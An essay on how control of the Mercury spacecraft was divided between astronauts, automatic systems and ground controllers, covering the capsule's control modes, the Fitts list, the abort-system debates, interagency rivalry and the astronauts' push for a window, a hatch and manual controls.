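# How pilots, engineers and agencies divided control between astronauts and machines, and what it shows about AI

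## What does it mean for a person or a machine to control a spacecraft?

Human spaceflight began in 1961 with spacecraft that could largely fly themselves. Automatic systems held the capsule steady, timed the main events of the flight and brought it home, and engineers on the ground could send some commands by radio. The people on board, most of them military pilots, wanted controls of their own. Pilots, engineers and government agencies in the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how much control authority a crew should have. Control authority is the power to decide and command what the vehicle does, whoever or whatever carries out the command. The argument has continued as the technology has changed. In the NASA engineering report *NESC GN&C TDT Best Practices*, Osborn-Hoff, Dennehy and Null (2022) still expected every crewed spacecraft to have some form of manual flight control,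 however automated it became.

Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, flew one-person capsules between 1961 and 1963. A capsule had to slow down to return from orbit, so it carried braking rockets, or retrorockets, on its blunt end. Before they fired, the capsule had to travel blunt end first, with its narrow end tilted about 34 degrees below the horizontal. At a wrong angle, some of the thrust went in the wrong direction, and the capsule could land far from the recovery ships. In a NASA paper, *The Pilot's Role During Mercury Systems Failures*, Boynton (1964) worked out that if the rockets never fired, the capsule would circle until the thin upper air dragged it down some days later, after the electrical power and life support had run out.

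The capsule could control its angle and fire its rockets automatically. Horizon scanners measured its angle relative to the Earth's horizon and corrected the gyroscopes, which tend to drift. An electronic unit compared the gyroscopes' reading with the intended angle and fired small hydrogen peroxide thrusters until the two agreed (engineers call this a feedback loop). Meanwhile, a series of timers and relays lit the rockets after a 30-second delay, provided that the capsule's angles were within set limits.

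A controller on the ground could also radio the order to fire. The order had to pass the same check on angles, so the controller could choose the moment but not waive the check.

The astronaut could also control the spacecraft's angles himself. He read them from his instruments or from the horizon in the window, moved a hand controller until they were right, and pressed a button to fire the rockets. Only he could throw the switch that bypassed the check on angles, and he could also skip the 30-second delay.

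### Mercury's four control modes

Controlling a spacecraft "by hand" could mean several things. Mercury had four ways of pointing the capsule, and its makers meant them to overlap. Twombly (1962), writing for the manufacturer McDonnell in *The Mercury Capsule Attitude Control System*, described the manual and automatic systems as a "redundant and integrated" whole. The capsule had two independent sets of tanks and thrusters, which engineers called the automatic and the manual supply. Boynton sorted the modes by which supply they used and how a command reached the thrusters.

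| Mode | What the astronaut does | Fuel supply | Linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stabilization and control system | Selects a setting and watches | Automatic | Electrical, automatic |
| Fly-by-wire | Commands the thrust with the stick | Automatic | Electrical, manual |
| Rate stabilization and control system | Sets a speed of rotation, which the system holds | Manual | Electrical, manual and automatic |
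| Manual proportional | Opens the thruster valves by a greater or smaller amount | Manual | Mechanical |

Even in automatic mode, the astronaut could choose among several settings. One saved fuel by holding the capsule's orientation in orbit loosely, to within about eight degrees. Others turned the capsule precisely to a commanded angle, positioned it for re-entry, or only damped its swinging.

Fly-by-wire let the astronaut fire the automatic system's thrusters without the electronic unit making the decisions. Moving the stick about a quarter of the way fired one-pound thrusters, and moving it three quarters of the way fired 24-pound ones. Later capsules had a switch that disabled the larger thrusters to prevent a careless movement from firing them. Fly-by-wire also used the automatic system's fuel supply, so an astronaut who took over late had only the fuel that remained in it.

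In the rate mode, person and machine shared a single manoeuvre. The astronaut chose how fast to turn, and the electronics held that speed. This used a lot of fuel, and NASA left the equipment out of the last capsule partly for that reason and partly to save weight. Manual proportional control was sluggish, but it used a direct mechanical linkage from the stick to the valves, so it would still work after a complete loss of electrical power.

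How these modes rank from most to least automatic depends on the criterion. Fly-by-wire is manual control if the criterion is who decides each movement, but it belongs with the automatic system if the criterion is what can break, since an empty tank or a dead thruster disables both. The historian Slava Gerovitch reached a similar view about Soviet spacecraft in NASA's *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Manned Space Program* (2023). Gerovitch rejected the idea of a straight line from total automation to complete manual control, because "manual" control always involves some technology and "automatic" control always involves some human input.

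Steering is also only one of the roles a person can have in a task. An astronaut performs the task when he turns the capsule with the stick, and supervises it when the automatic system turns the capsule and he watches the result. Mercury had a panel with push buttons and lights that showed whether each major event had happened on time. If a light fails to come on and the astronaut presses the button, he is acting as a backup to the automatic system.

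Manual override goes further than manual backup because it lets a person stop, replace or pre-empt an automatic action, even one the machine is carrying out exactly as its designers intended. Boynton's example was an automatic sequence about to discard the retrorockets before they had fired. An astronaut acting as a backup only needs to notice that something has not happened, but to override he has to judge that a machine which seems to be working is about to do harm, and other people have to accept that the judgment is his to make.

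An astronaut may have a switch on his panel but lack the authority to use it. Flight rules may forbid him to touch it or require him to ask the ground first. In his NASA chapter, Gerovitch therefore separates the division of functions between person and machine from the division of authority between the person on board and the people on the ground. In his view, some Soviet missions failed because cosmonauts lacked the authority to use the manual functions they had.

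### Which tasks suit people and which suit machines

Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which tasks a person does and which a machine does. Research on it goes back to a report on air traffic control by ten psychologists. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compared people with the machines of their day and set out what later writers named the Fitts list.

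According to this list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

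Since people are generally better at judgment and machines at precision, a sensible starting point for the braking manoeuvre is to have a machine hold the angle while the rockets burn and a person judge whether a sensor's reading is believable. But that comparison doesn't settle which of them should make the final decision if they disagree about the angle, or who should be responsible for the result.

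Fitts and colleagues offered their comparisons of people and machines only as "a starting point". They treated the division of responsibility between people as a separate problem, on which they had very little research. Their rule of thumb was that the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information arises. In Mercury, that rule could favor either the astronaut, who could see the horizon, or the controllers, who had the radar tracks.

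They also had doubts about the role that Mercury's designers first gave the astronaut. People were "poor monitors", they wrote, inclined to grow bored and inattentive, and designers should be very cautious about assuming that someone could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. They thought that machines should, in general, monitor people. A missile engineer could read this as a reason to keep the astronaut out of the control loop altogether, while a test pilot could read it as a reason to have the astronaut fly from the start, so that he stayed alert and in practice. The psychology supports either reading, and the choice depends on things that the list does not measure, such as how far one trusts the machine and what one thinks the person is there for.

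*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects sixty years of criticism of the list. The list leaves out motivation, social values and the organisation in which people work. It assigns each task permanently to one party, though a task can pass back and forth during a flight. Automating one part of a job also changes the rest of it, often in ways that the designers did not foresee. Machines have also improved since 1951, when Fitts and his colleagues knew of none that could reason inductively. By 2011 machine learning had given computers a form of that ability. Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

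De Winter and Dodou still defend the list because, they say, it captures the main regularity in automation, which is that people hand over the tasks that machines do better. They treat it as a theory that explains allocations already made, not as a guide to engineering decisions. That defence is reasonable, but a pilot or rocket designer in 1959 would have wanted such a list to help make those decisions.

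### The groups and their claims

Test piloting was a young profession in the 1950s. In another chapter of the NASA volume, David Mindell, a historian of technology, describes test pilots who worked scientifically, flew new aircraft to collect data, and increasingly had engineering training. A pilot's opinion of how an aircraft behaved counted as part of the data. The public, however, saw test pilots as daredevils. The Society of Experimental Test Pilots was founded in 1955 and describes its purpose as promoting air safety and sound aeronautical design. Its members spent much of the next few years debating the proper role of the pilot, as computers entered the cockpit and missiles flew without pilots.

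Their closest allies were aeronautical engineers. At Langley, a government research centre in Virginia, Robert Gilruth's group had specialised in "flying qualities", or how well an aircraft's behaviour suits the person flying it. That group became the core of the Space Task Group, the NASA team that managed Project Mercury, so the programme's managers came from a tradition of designing machines with a pilot in mind.

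Mercury's rockets came from missile programs. Wernher von Braun's Army team in Huntsville, Alabama, built the Redstone, which launched the first short Mercury flights, and the Air Force and its contractors developed the Atlas, which put later capsules into orbit. Joachim Kuettner had been a test pilot before joining von Braun. *Man-Rating the Machines*, a chapter of NASA's official history of Mercury, quotes him as saying that in aviation the man is an "integral part of the machine" and that his decisions are probably the greatest contribution to his own safety. A missile had to guide itself, and once it failed there was no reason to keep it from blowing up, because a warhead is useful only on its target. Engineers from aviation and from missiles were bound to see the person in the capsule differently, and in 1959 they argued over how automatic Mercury should be.

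Flight controllers followed the capsule from the ground by radio and radar. Test pilots had always worked closely with engineers on the ground, and in spaceflight this collaboration became much closer. The sponsoring agencies oversaw all of these people. NASA, a civilian agency founded in 1958, ran Mercury, and the Defense Department supplied rockets, launch support and recovery forces. In the Soviet Union, design bureaus built the spacecraft, and the first cosmonauts were military pilots.

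The sociologist Andrew Abbott provided terms for describing what such groups compete over. Earlier scholars had mostly studied how professions organise themselves. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986, online 2018), a paper on lawyers, Abbott argued that control of work matters more, and that competition for it determines the history of professions. He extended this into a general theory in *The System of Professions* (1988). An occupation's jurisdiction is its recognised claim to do and control a certain kind of work. Its professional identity is what its members take themselves to be and which tasks they regard as properly theirs.

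Abbott, quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), wrote that any trade can obtain a licence, but only one with a body of abstract knowledge can "redefine its problems and tasks, defend them from interlopers" and take over new ones. Spaceflight was a new task in 1958. Pilots could claim the job of pointing a capsule as a form of flying, and they had years of flight-test data to support them. Engineers could claim it as a problem in guidance and control theory that they had already solved for missiles.

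New technology does not necessarily shrink a profession's jurisdiction. In his NASA chapter, Mindell gives the example of instrument flying. When gyroscopic instruments first let pilots fly through cloud, some pilots objected to the decline of flying by feel, but the instruments also opened long commercial routes in bad weather and raised the profession's prestige.

Abbott's account can explain why a group pressed for certain controls, but it cannot show that the group was wrong to do so. Pilots may want a stick because flying is their job, and may also be right that it makes the capsule safer. Abbott also based the theory on professions such as law and medicine, whereas astronauts and rocket engineers depended on governments that could settle a dispute through budgets and appointments. Government agencies had their own jurisdictions to protect. According to *Man-Rating the Machines*, the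 Space Task Group asked in mid-1959 to grow from 388 posts to 718. It warned that without the extra people, either the schedule would slip badly or NASA would lose control of Mercury "to the military or to industry".

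## Who wanted Mercury to fly itself, and who wanted a pilot?

The Mercury capsule needed automatic controls whatever the astronaut's role, because NASA planned to fly it empty or with animals aboard before risking an astronaut, and because it had to be able to bring an astronaut home if he lost consciousness. Between 1958 and 1960, engineers, pilots and doctors argued over how much a healthy astronaut should be able to do himself, and over who or what should decide to abandon a failing rocket during launch.

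Joachim Kuettner had worked in both aviation and missile engineering, the two traditions that met in Mercury. He had been a test pilot for Messerschmitt in wartime Germany, and in 1944 was one of the first to test a piloted version of the V-1 flying bomb. By 1959 he was von Braun's project engineer for the Redstone. *Man-Rating the Machines* quotes at length from his 1962 essay, which called the aviator an integral part of his machine and also compared how aircraft and missiles handled emergencies. As far as he knew, aviation had never needed a fully automatic escape system. Missile engineers had spent twenty years pursuing range and accuracy, and with no payload to save, they even accepted aerodynamically unstable rockets that would flip over and break apart if they lost thrust. Kuettner compared putting a cabin on such a rocket to switching a train between parallel tracks at the last minute,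 when the main thing is not to derail it.

He admitted this was an oversimplification, but it helps explain why a former test pilot might want an automatic escape system. A pilot's judgment can't protect him if the vehicle breaks up before he has time to act.

### Why Huntsville called the astronaut a passenger

Before NASA took charge of human spaceflight, von Braun's group in Huntsville had proposed Project Adam, in which a man would ride a Redstone up and come down without steering anything. If the rocket failed on the launch pad, the escape system would have thrown his compartment sideways into a tank of water. The Huntsville engineers kept this view of the astronaut's role when they worked on Mercury, and throughout 1959 they called the astronaut an "occupant" or "passenger".

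They also trusted their rocket less than its new customers did. The Redstone's nickname was "Old Reliable", but its builders regarded reliability as only a concept and put safety ahead of it, which to them meant making escape automatic wherever possible. In June 1959 Fred Brandner, a Huntsville engineer, described how to do this. A missile had far too many parts for a sensor on each one, and so many sensors would make the rocket less safe. But many different failures had the same few effects, so Brandner proposed to measure only the rocket's angle and rate of turn, its electrical supplies, and the pressure in its combustion chamber. If any of these passed a set limit, the capsule would separate from the rocket and descend by parachute, without waiting for anyone's decision.

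### Positive and negative redundancy

The Space Task Group agreed that an automatic escape system was necessary but worried that it would fire when it should not. Huntsville wanted what Kuettner called "positive redundancy", duplicate equipment to make sure that an abort happened whenever one was required. The Space Task Group wanted more "negative redundancy", Kuettner's term for preventing any abort that was not essential.

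It is hard to catch every emergency and also avoid false alarms. Suppose two sensors watch for the same fault, and each independently misses one real emergency in 100 and gives a false alarm on one flight in 100. If either sensor can trigger the escape, an emergency goes undetected only when both fail, which happens one time in 10,000. But a false alarm from either sensor ends the flight, so about one flight in 50 is wrongly aborted. If both sensors have to agree, only one flight in 10,000 is wrongly aborted, but a single dead sensor can leave the astronaut on an exploding rocket, and about one emergency in 50 is missed.

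Engineers on the project called this a conflict between pilot safety and mission success. Philip Culbertson, who managed Mercury work at the company that built the Atlas, later explained that a successful mission kept the pilot safe, but measures to protect him did not always improve the mission's chances.

An accident in August 1959 showed that the protective equipment could be a hazard. NASA was preparing to test the escape rocket on a small booster called Little Joe. Half an hour before launch, the escape rocket fired on its own and carried off the capsule, leaving the booster on its launcher. Investigators traced the fault to an electrical leak through a coil. Designers had added the coil partly to protect animals from too sudden an abort and partly to keep the booster from being destroyed by accident.

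The Space Task Group also had evidence for its side. Its mathematicians reviewed the records of more than 60 Redstone and about 30 Atlas launches and found fewer catastrophic failures than they had expected. They concluded that the hardest problem would be avoiding "nuisance aborts". They also disliked how much Huntsville wanted to change. NASA had chosen the Redstone because it was an existing rocket with a flight record, but the number of changes was growing towards about 800, and that record would no longer apply to a rocket altered so much.

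Charles Mathews, who ran operations for the Space Task Group, worked out ground rules with Brandner and others. The automatic system would act only on imminent catastrophe, which they defined as a situation that left no time for an intelligent decision. In doubtful cases, the design would favour protecting the pilot. All the warning signals would also appear on the astronaut's panel, so that he and ground controllers could judge for themselves lesser problems such as a partial loss of thrust or a drift off course.

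The Atlas team followed much the same principle. Four people could order an abort by pushing a button: the test conductor, the flight director, the range safety officer and the astronaut, whose button was under his left thumb. But the buttons had built-in delays and only supplemented the automatic system while the Atlas was firing.

### The case for keeping the pilot's hands off

Control in orbit was a more open question, because there was usually time to think. John R. Pierce, head of research at Bell Telephone Laboratories and a pioneer of communication satellites, put the case for automation most bluntly. He said that all it would take to ruin everything was a skilled space pilot "with his hands itching for the controls". He worried that test pilots' skill and habits would lead them to interfere with a machine that was working properly, and the better a pilot thought he was, the more likely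 he might be to do it.

Others made a more technical argument for keeping the cockpit simple. In March 1959 a study group at Minneapolis-Honeywell, which was developing the capsule's automatic controls, reported to McDonnell on how to lay out the cockpit. Since the capsule did not behave like an aeroplane, the group saw no apparent need for complex displays at the expense of reliability. Every control for the astronaut added wiring, valves or weight to a capsule that was already too heavy, and gave it another part that could break. The direct mechanical controls were oversized and used fuel wastefully.

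Edward Jones, a psychologist at McDonnell, told the American Rocket Society in November 1959 that there had been serious discussions of anaesthetising or tranquillising the astronaut so that he could not interfere. Within the programme, the people least keen on manual overrides were flight controllers and electronics engineers who had guided supersonic interceptors from the ground. They had seen remote control work, so they had good reason to trust it.

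The medical doubts were about whether an astronaut could fly at all. In early 1959 NASA's leaders told Congress that weightlessness was the least understood of the stresses he would face. Specialists disagreed about how worrying this was. Siegfried Gerathewohl and George Steinkamp thought people were more ready to fly in the machines than the machines were to carry them. But Colonel Paul Campbell, head of space medicine at the Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine, thought machines had advanced "far beyond man's capability" in two or three years. Space Task Group engineers were less worried, and pointed out that swimmers seemed to enjoy being nearly weightless.

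Nobody had good evidence of how weightlessness would affect a pilot's performance on a long flight. An aircraft flying over the top of an arc could make its occupants weightless for about 15 seconds in a transport plane, or about a minute in a jet fighter. In a letter to James Stockdale (1959), John Glenn, one of the seven Mercury astronauts, described eating, drinking and practising mechanical tasks on such flights, and wrote that he had "finally found the element in which I belong". But feeling well for a minute could not show how someone would perform after several hours. This uncertainty was a good reason to have an automatic system that could bring the capsule home. It was a weaker reason to withhold manual controls, since one purpose of Mercury was to find out whether a person could fly in space, which required letting someone try.

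### The case for a pilot

Brigadier General Homer Boushey, the Air Force's director of advanced technology, gave Congress the opposite view in January 1959. He distinguished a piloted spacecraft, in which the pilot "operates controls and directs the vehicle", from one that carried a man to see how he reacted. He argued from high-speed research flights that piloted aircraft brought back data more effectively and more cheaply than unmanned ones. He also said people would be needed to meet another craft in orbit and to make controlled landings, and that their reliability alone would justify carrying them.

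But Boushey's evidence came from aircraft, and Mercury missions did not include the tasks he listed. The capsule could not change its orbit to meet another craft, and it came down under a parachute. His argument was stronger as a forecast of what later spacecraft would need than as a reason to give Mercury a control stick.

Space Task Group engineers argued at length over whether the astronaut should be "in the loop" or "out of the loop" for each task. Most of the engineers from NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), usually voted to give him as active a role as possible. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of the Apollo lunar missions, Mercury's designers intended from the start that the pilot would always have some control and be able to take over critical systems.

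The same history treats the choice of test pilots as astronauts as a decision in favour of active control. It had that effect, but the reason for it was partly administrative. NASA had meant to invite applications from several occupations. President Eisenhower told it to choose from military test pilots instead, which simplified selection, kept out unsuitable applicants and avoided new security checks. The seven men chosen, who started work in April 1959, insisted on as much responsibility for flying the capsule as was feasible.

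Jones made the most careful argument for an active astronaut. He criticised the Honeywell reports for their "wooden man" approach. In August 1959 he and a colleague, David Grober, accepted that automatic control came first and described the astronaut as a "redundant component" who could take over functions once he had diagnosed a problem. But they argued that this would not be easy, because the capsule could fail in a vast number of ways that were hard to tell apart. They expected operating it to be at least as difficult as flying a high-performance aircraft. McDonnell had assumed in its reliability calculations that the crew would never make a mistake.

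This argument gave neither side everything it wanted. If diagnosis was hard, the astronaut needed proper instruments, controls and training, and he would still sometimes get it wrong. But by November, Jones and John Yardley, who led the capsule's development at McDonnell, had convinced most of the company's engineers with it that the astronaut should be in the loop more often than out of it. The astronauts, who generally resented psychologists, had not expected to find some of their best allies among them.

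### Slayton's speech to the test pilots

On 9 October 1959 Donald "Deke" Slayton, an Air Force test pilot and one of the seven Mercury astronauts, spoke to the Society of Experimental Test Pilots in Los Angeles. He began with the engineer who said, half seriously, that Mercury would be much simpler without "the bloody astronaut", and the military man who wondered whether a trained chimpanzee or the village idiot might do as well as a test pilot.

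Slayton replied to the engineer that if you eliminate the astronaut, there is no place for man in space. That is true, but it assumes that putting people in space is worth the trouble, and it does not show that a person would make the capsule work better. Slayton admitted that his answer would not satisfy the military critic either, who accepted that someone should go and asked only what sort of person it should be.

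He answered that an early spaceflight was an experiment, and its crew should be whoever could collect "maximum valid data in minimum time" under bad conditions. Experimental test pilots had been trained to operate unfamiliar craft, observe how the craft behaved and analyse the results. Sending anyone else, he argued, would be like giving a recent flying-school graduate the first flight of the B-70, a new supersonic bomber. With so much money and effort at stake, it made sense to send an expert.

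This part of Slayton's speech holds up fairly well, and people could check it by comparing what test pilots and others reported from the same kind of flight. But it supports less than he wanted. Someone can observe and report expertly while an automatic system steers, so the need for good data justifies a trained observer but doesn't settle how much of the flying he should do. In making the B-70 comparison, Slayton also assumed that skill in an aircraft carries over to a capsule, which the Honeywell group had questioned and nobody had yet tested in space.

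Slayton also spoke about the future of his profession. He said that he hated to hear anyone claim that non-pilots could perform the mission effectively. If they were right, the "aircraft driver" could soon "count himself among the dinosaurs". This gave pilots a reason to hope that the claim was false, but it was not evidence against it. He also argued that only people qualified to join the society he was addressing should make the first spaceflights. In Abbott's terms, this was an unusually direct claim to jurisdiction, since it would have made the profession's own membership standard the entry requirement for space. Slayton's fear for his profession does not discredit his argument about data, but it would have given him a motive to make that argument even if it had been weaker.

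Slayton had to win over the test pilots in his audience as well as the engineers. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* explains that most test pilots did not know how the project was developing and thought Mercury offered them no future and little useful experience. They could see that the capsule would fly first without a man, and they had an attractive alternative in the X-15, a rocket plane flown by a pilot, which had made its first powered flight only three weeks before. Slayton blamed part of Mercury's reputation on earlier Air Force and Army plans, which he dismissed as "man in a barrel" approaches. If leading test pilots agreed that the job was beneath them, the astronauts would have trouble convincing engineers that only a test pilot could do it.

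### How agency rivalry coloured the argument

The competition Slayton alluded to began before NASA existed. In January 1958, the Air Force directive *Advanced Hypersonic Research Aircraft* (1958) ordered work with NACA on an early manned orbit. Around the same time, companies presented their ideas to the Air Force at a conference in Ohio. Adelbert Tischler, a NACA rocket engineer, summarised them in *Minimum Man-In-Space Proposals Presented at WADC* (1958). Several companies favoured a simple capsule as the obvious way of "beating the Russians and the Army into space". In the version from Avco, a missile contractor, the man was "strictly passenger". The aircraft makers Bell, Northrop and Republic called that kind of flight a stunt and recommended winged gliders. Gliders would take longer to develop, but aircraft makers were well placed to build them.

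The resentments remained after NASA won the manned programme later in 1958. *Man-Rating the Machines* treats Boushey's scorn for passengers as a leftover from this contest, and his remarks helped to put the Space Task Group on the defensive. Air Force officers also mocked the group's plan to use the Atlas "as is" through the name of the rocket's escape system. The system's engineers wanted to call it the "abort sensing system", but someone in authority lengthened this to Abort Sensing and Implementation System, or ASIS.

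The Army also had grievances. In mid-1959 NASA cancelled a planned series of Mercury flights on the Army's Jupiter missile, which left von Braun's 4,000 people with a much smaller part in the programme. The Army had no astronauts, even though its rocket was to launch the first one. George Low explained in his memorandum *Pilot Selection for Project Mercury* (1959) that an Army representative had appeared to agree to the selection criteria, but no Army pilot met them. NASA reviewed the files of six who came close and rejected them all.

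On the day of Slayton's speech, von Braun wrote to Gilruth, the head of the Space Task Group, about McDonnell's workmanship. Visitors from Huntsville had seen workers using soldering irons that were too powerful for small connectors and hiding poor joints under sealing compound. Von Braun warned that aircraft methods of soldering were "simply not acceptable in the missile field", where one bad connection might kill the astronaut. Logsdon and Launius (2008), in *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of NASA documents, note that Kuettner apparently drafted the letter. They read it as both a sincere warning and a dig at a friendly rival. The complaint could well have been correct, and it also had missile engineers inspecting an aircraft company's work. Twelve days later Eisenhower announced that von Braun's group would move to NASA, which turned the quarrel between agencies into one within NASA.

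Rivalry explains the tone of the dispute better than it explains the technical positions. A group's views were easier to predict from what it was building, and how that machine tended to fail, than from which agency paid it. In the Air Force, Boushey called for pilots while the Atlas team built an escape system that put human judgment second. Kuettner and Bernhard Hohmann, who supervised the pilot safety programme for the Atlas, were both former test pilots, but they worked on automatic escape because their rockets could destroy themselves faster than a person could react.

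### Kraft's reversal

Christopher Kraft, the Space Task Group's chief flight director, spoke just before Slayton at the test pilots' meeting. He described the tracking network and the plan for an orbital flight, but didn't give his opinion of the astronaut's role until after the programme ended, in *A Review of Knowledge Acquired from the First Manned Satellite Program* (1963). He wrote that nobody knew at the beginning what people could do in space, so the critical functions had to be automatic and the man was essentially "riding along as a passenger, an observer". Once astronauts had flown, the philosophy "changed 180 degrees", and success depended on the man backing up equipment that could fail.

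*Man-Rating the Machines* presents this as Kraft confessing an old bias. The paper itself reads more like an account of how the design developed, in which the early caution came from ignorance of human abilities. It is still a significant concession from a flight director, whose own staff could have claimed much of the astronaut's work.

Kraft probably overstated the change and dated it too late. He traced it to the first orbital flights with astronauts, in 1962, but the next chapter of the Mercury history, *Machine-Rating the Men*, places it earlier. By the middle of 1960, before any astronaut had flown, the developers had lost much of their faith in automatic equipment after repeated trouble with it, and they had begun to think that training people might be simpler than perfecting machines. The early design already gave the astronaut some manual control, and at the end of the programme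 Kraft still described him as a backup to automatic systems, so the astronaut did not go from passenger to pilot in command.

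## What controls did the Mercury astronauts obtain, and how?

The Mercury capsule would have had manual controls even if the astronauts had not asked for them. The seven astronauts' first major textbook was a manual that McDonnell distributed in May 1959, about a month after NASA introduced them to the press. According to *Man-Rating the Machines*, the manual's diagrams showed more than 60 places where the pilot could try a second way of doing a task if equipment failed. The astronauts changed some features of the capsule, pressed for more use of others, and cared a good deal about names.

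Some of the control the Mercury astronauts gained was symbolic, meaning it gave them status, reassurance or responsibility but little practical power over the outcome. A feature that gave symbolic control could also be useful in flight. Most of the evidence about who asked for which features comes from the astronauts. *Occupational Identity Formation in Unsaturated Spaces* (Micelotta, Cappellaro and colleagues, 2026) brings much of it together in a study of how astronauts came to understand their new occupation.

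### The window

When Alan Shepard made the first American spaceflight in May 1961, his capsule had a periscope and two small portholes at the sides. The astronauts had asked for a better window. Walter Schirra, one of the seven, wrote in their 1962 collective memoir, *We Seven*, that a pilot of any craft needs a clear view of his surroundings to keep his bearings. "We were persistent, and we finally got our way," he wrote. The new window came too late for Shepard, but Gus Grissom had it on the next flight, that July, and so did everyone after him.

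This is the best supported of the astronauts' claims. Schirra wrote soon after the events, and NASA's official history of Mercury supports his account. According to its section *Seven Astronauts-In-Training*, the astronauts' work had "some direct effect" on the redesign of the window, the hatch, the cockpit layout and the pressure suit.

The periscope already let an astronaut check the capsule's angle by eye, and the window improved that check. The window was useful in 1963, when Gordon Cooper had to line up the capsule for re-entry by hand after his automatic controls failed.

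The window was also a mark of being a pilot. In *The Right Stuff* (1979), his retelling of the Mercury story, the journalist Tom Wolfe cited the lack of a window as evidence that the astronauts were not flying anything. "The Mercury capsule was not a ship," he wrote, in a passage that National Geographic's *A space story that wasn't about space* quotes, and there "wasn't even a window to look out". Mercury's window helped the astronaut control the capsule only because, unlike an airline passenger, he also had a stick.

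### The stick and the thrusters

An aeroplane pilot uses a stick to raise or lower the nose and to roll, and pedals to swing the nose from side to side. The capsule had no room for pedals, so the astronaut had to control all three movements with one controller in his right hand. In a 1998 interview quoted by Micelotta and colleagues, Schirra recalled that "we had to make a hand controller", but "we" could mean the astronauts, the engineers or both. Grissom specialised in the control system and followed the controls engineers' work closely, so the astronauts probably influenced the details. But the control system isn't on the official history's list of things they helped to redesign.

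The evidence that the astronauts were responsible for the manual thrusters is weaker. Micelotta and colleagues write that the astronauts asked for these thrusters to manoeuvre during re-entry. They cite a 1998 interview with Cooper, but the words they quote are about developing "a technique for flying" that left less to the autopilot, which concerns procedure rather than hardware. Since the designers had planned some manual control from the start, the astronauts more probably pressed for better controls and more chances to use them.

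These controls gave the astronaut real power over the capsule, but he could not fly it to a runway. The stick also mattered to his standing. Schirra said that he and his colleagues "wanted to replace chimpanzees" and to prove that they could fly the vehicle. In January 1961, before Shepard's flight, NASA had launched a Redstone carrying a chimpanzee named Ham, who could pull levers on cue but couldn't judge whether the capsule was pointing the right way.

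### The hatch

In the original design, the astronaut climbed out through the narrow end of the capsule, which was difficult in a pressure suit and harder still if he was injured. Shepard's capsule had a side hatch with a mechanical latch, and Grissom's had a lighter one with explosive bolts. Shepard specialized in recovery at sea, including getting out of the capsule, so he was well placed to press for a better exit.

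In May 1960 Shepard and Lee McMillion, a Space Task Group engineer, suggested giving the astronaut a personal parachute so that he could also use the explosive hatch to bail out. He could jump if the escape tower failed to come away during a Redstone flight or if both main parachutes failed. *Seven Astronauts-In-Training* links the proposal to the Air Force balloonist Joseph Kittinger, who had jumped twice from above 74,000 feet in late 1959.

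The hatch let the astronaut control how and when he left the capsule, but not the flight itself. Its value was almost entirely practical, although test pilots were used to deciding for themselves when to abandon an aircraft. It also added a new risk. Grissom's hatch blew off too early after he came down in the Atlantic, and his capsule flooded and sank.

### "Pilot" and "spacecraft"

In 1959 nearly everyone called the vehicle that was to carry Huntsville's "passenger" a capsule. The vocabulary changed slowly. A photograph caption in the December 1961 issue of NASA's staff newspaper, Space News Roundup, used both "spacecraft" and "capsule" for the vehicle that had just carried another chimpanzee, Enos, around the Earth. In 1962 McDonnell's Twombly still used "capsule" in the title of his paper on the control system.

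The new words didn't come only from the astronauts. General Boushey had spoken to Congress about "piloted spacecraft" in January 1959, before NASA had chosen any astronauts. But the words clearly mattered to the astronauts. Schirra wrote in his 1988 memoir that people who don't fly the spacecraft should not be called astronauts, however important their duties.

The name gave the astronauts no control over the spacecraft in flight, so its role there was purely symbolic. On the ground, it could help decide who got the job. When NASA sought its second group of astronauts in 1962, it described them as "spacecraft pilots" and asked for experienced jet test pilots with engineering training. A geologist or a doctor was unlikely to apply under that description.

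### Who first said "spam in a can"?

Other test pilots called the Mercury astronaut "spam in a can", the phrase people now remember about him. Spam is a brand of tinned pork, and the taunt meant that he had no more part in the flight than any other cargo. It hurt because the astronauts valued these pilots' opinion most.

Micelotta and colleagues credit the joke to Chuck Yeager, the Air Force test pilot who first flew faster than sound, but they cite only Wolfe's book and the 1983 film based on it. Sky at Night Magazine's *Who were America's first astronauts?* attributes it less specifically, to Air Force pilots "like" Yeager. Warren-Findley's *The Collier as Commemoration*, an essay in a NASA history volume, attributes the view to test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Satcom Guru's *Spam in a can* (2017) reproduces that passage.

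According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Remembering Tom Wolfe and Right Stuff* (2018), Wolfe was writing about 15 years after the events and worked extensively with Yeager to understand the test pilots' culture. He was therefore not a neutral recorder of what the Edwards pilots had said. Yeager may well have used the phrase, but this evidence does not show that he coined it. It is safer to attribute it to the Edwards pilots as a group.

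The date of the phrase also matters because Micelotta and colleagues argue that outrage at the taunt prompted the astronauts to challenge the role NASA had given them. Similar mockery began early enough to fit this account, since Slayton was already answering jokes about chimpanzees and village idiots in October 1959. But the astronauts had good reasons to want a window and a hatch regardless of the teasing, because they might have to find the horizon or get out of a sinking capsule.

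### How seven new employees changed the design

Micelotta and colleagues studied how a new occupation forms an identity. They collected more than 24,000 pages of material from 1958 to 1974, including 56 interviews with 36 astronauts, 34 autobiographies, 344 issues of NASA's staff newspaper and 85 issues of *Life* magazine. They focused on 65 astronauts NASA selected between 1959 and 1967. They read the material in chronological order and marked passages in which astronauts described themselves, their work and their dealings with others, then grouped these into broader categories until they had a general model.

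Earlier researchers, many of them building on Abbott, held that people in a new occupation form its identity by competing with established occupations. Micelotta and colleagues argue that the Mercury astronauts had no competitors, because the government had created their job and reserved it for them. They call this an "unsaturated space" and argue that newcomers to such a space bring an identity from their old occupation, as the astronauts did from military test piloting.

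That identity did not fit the job, which a 1959 manual described as mostly watching automatic systems and reporting on the capsule and the astronaut's own reactions. People who join an established occupation usually adapt to its work, but this job also changed to suit the astronauts. They gained more of a flying role and in return played down their military side. At a civilian agency, they stopped using ranks and settled their disagreements in private meetings they called "seances". Their new identity still centered on being test pilots.

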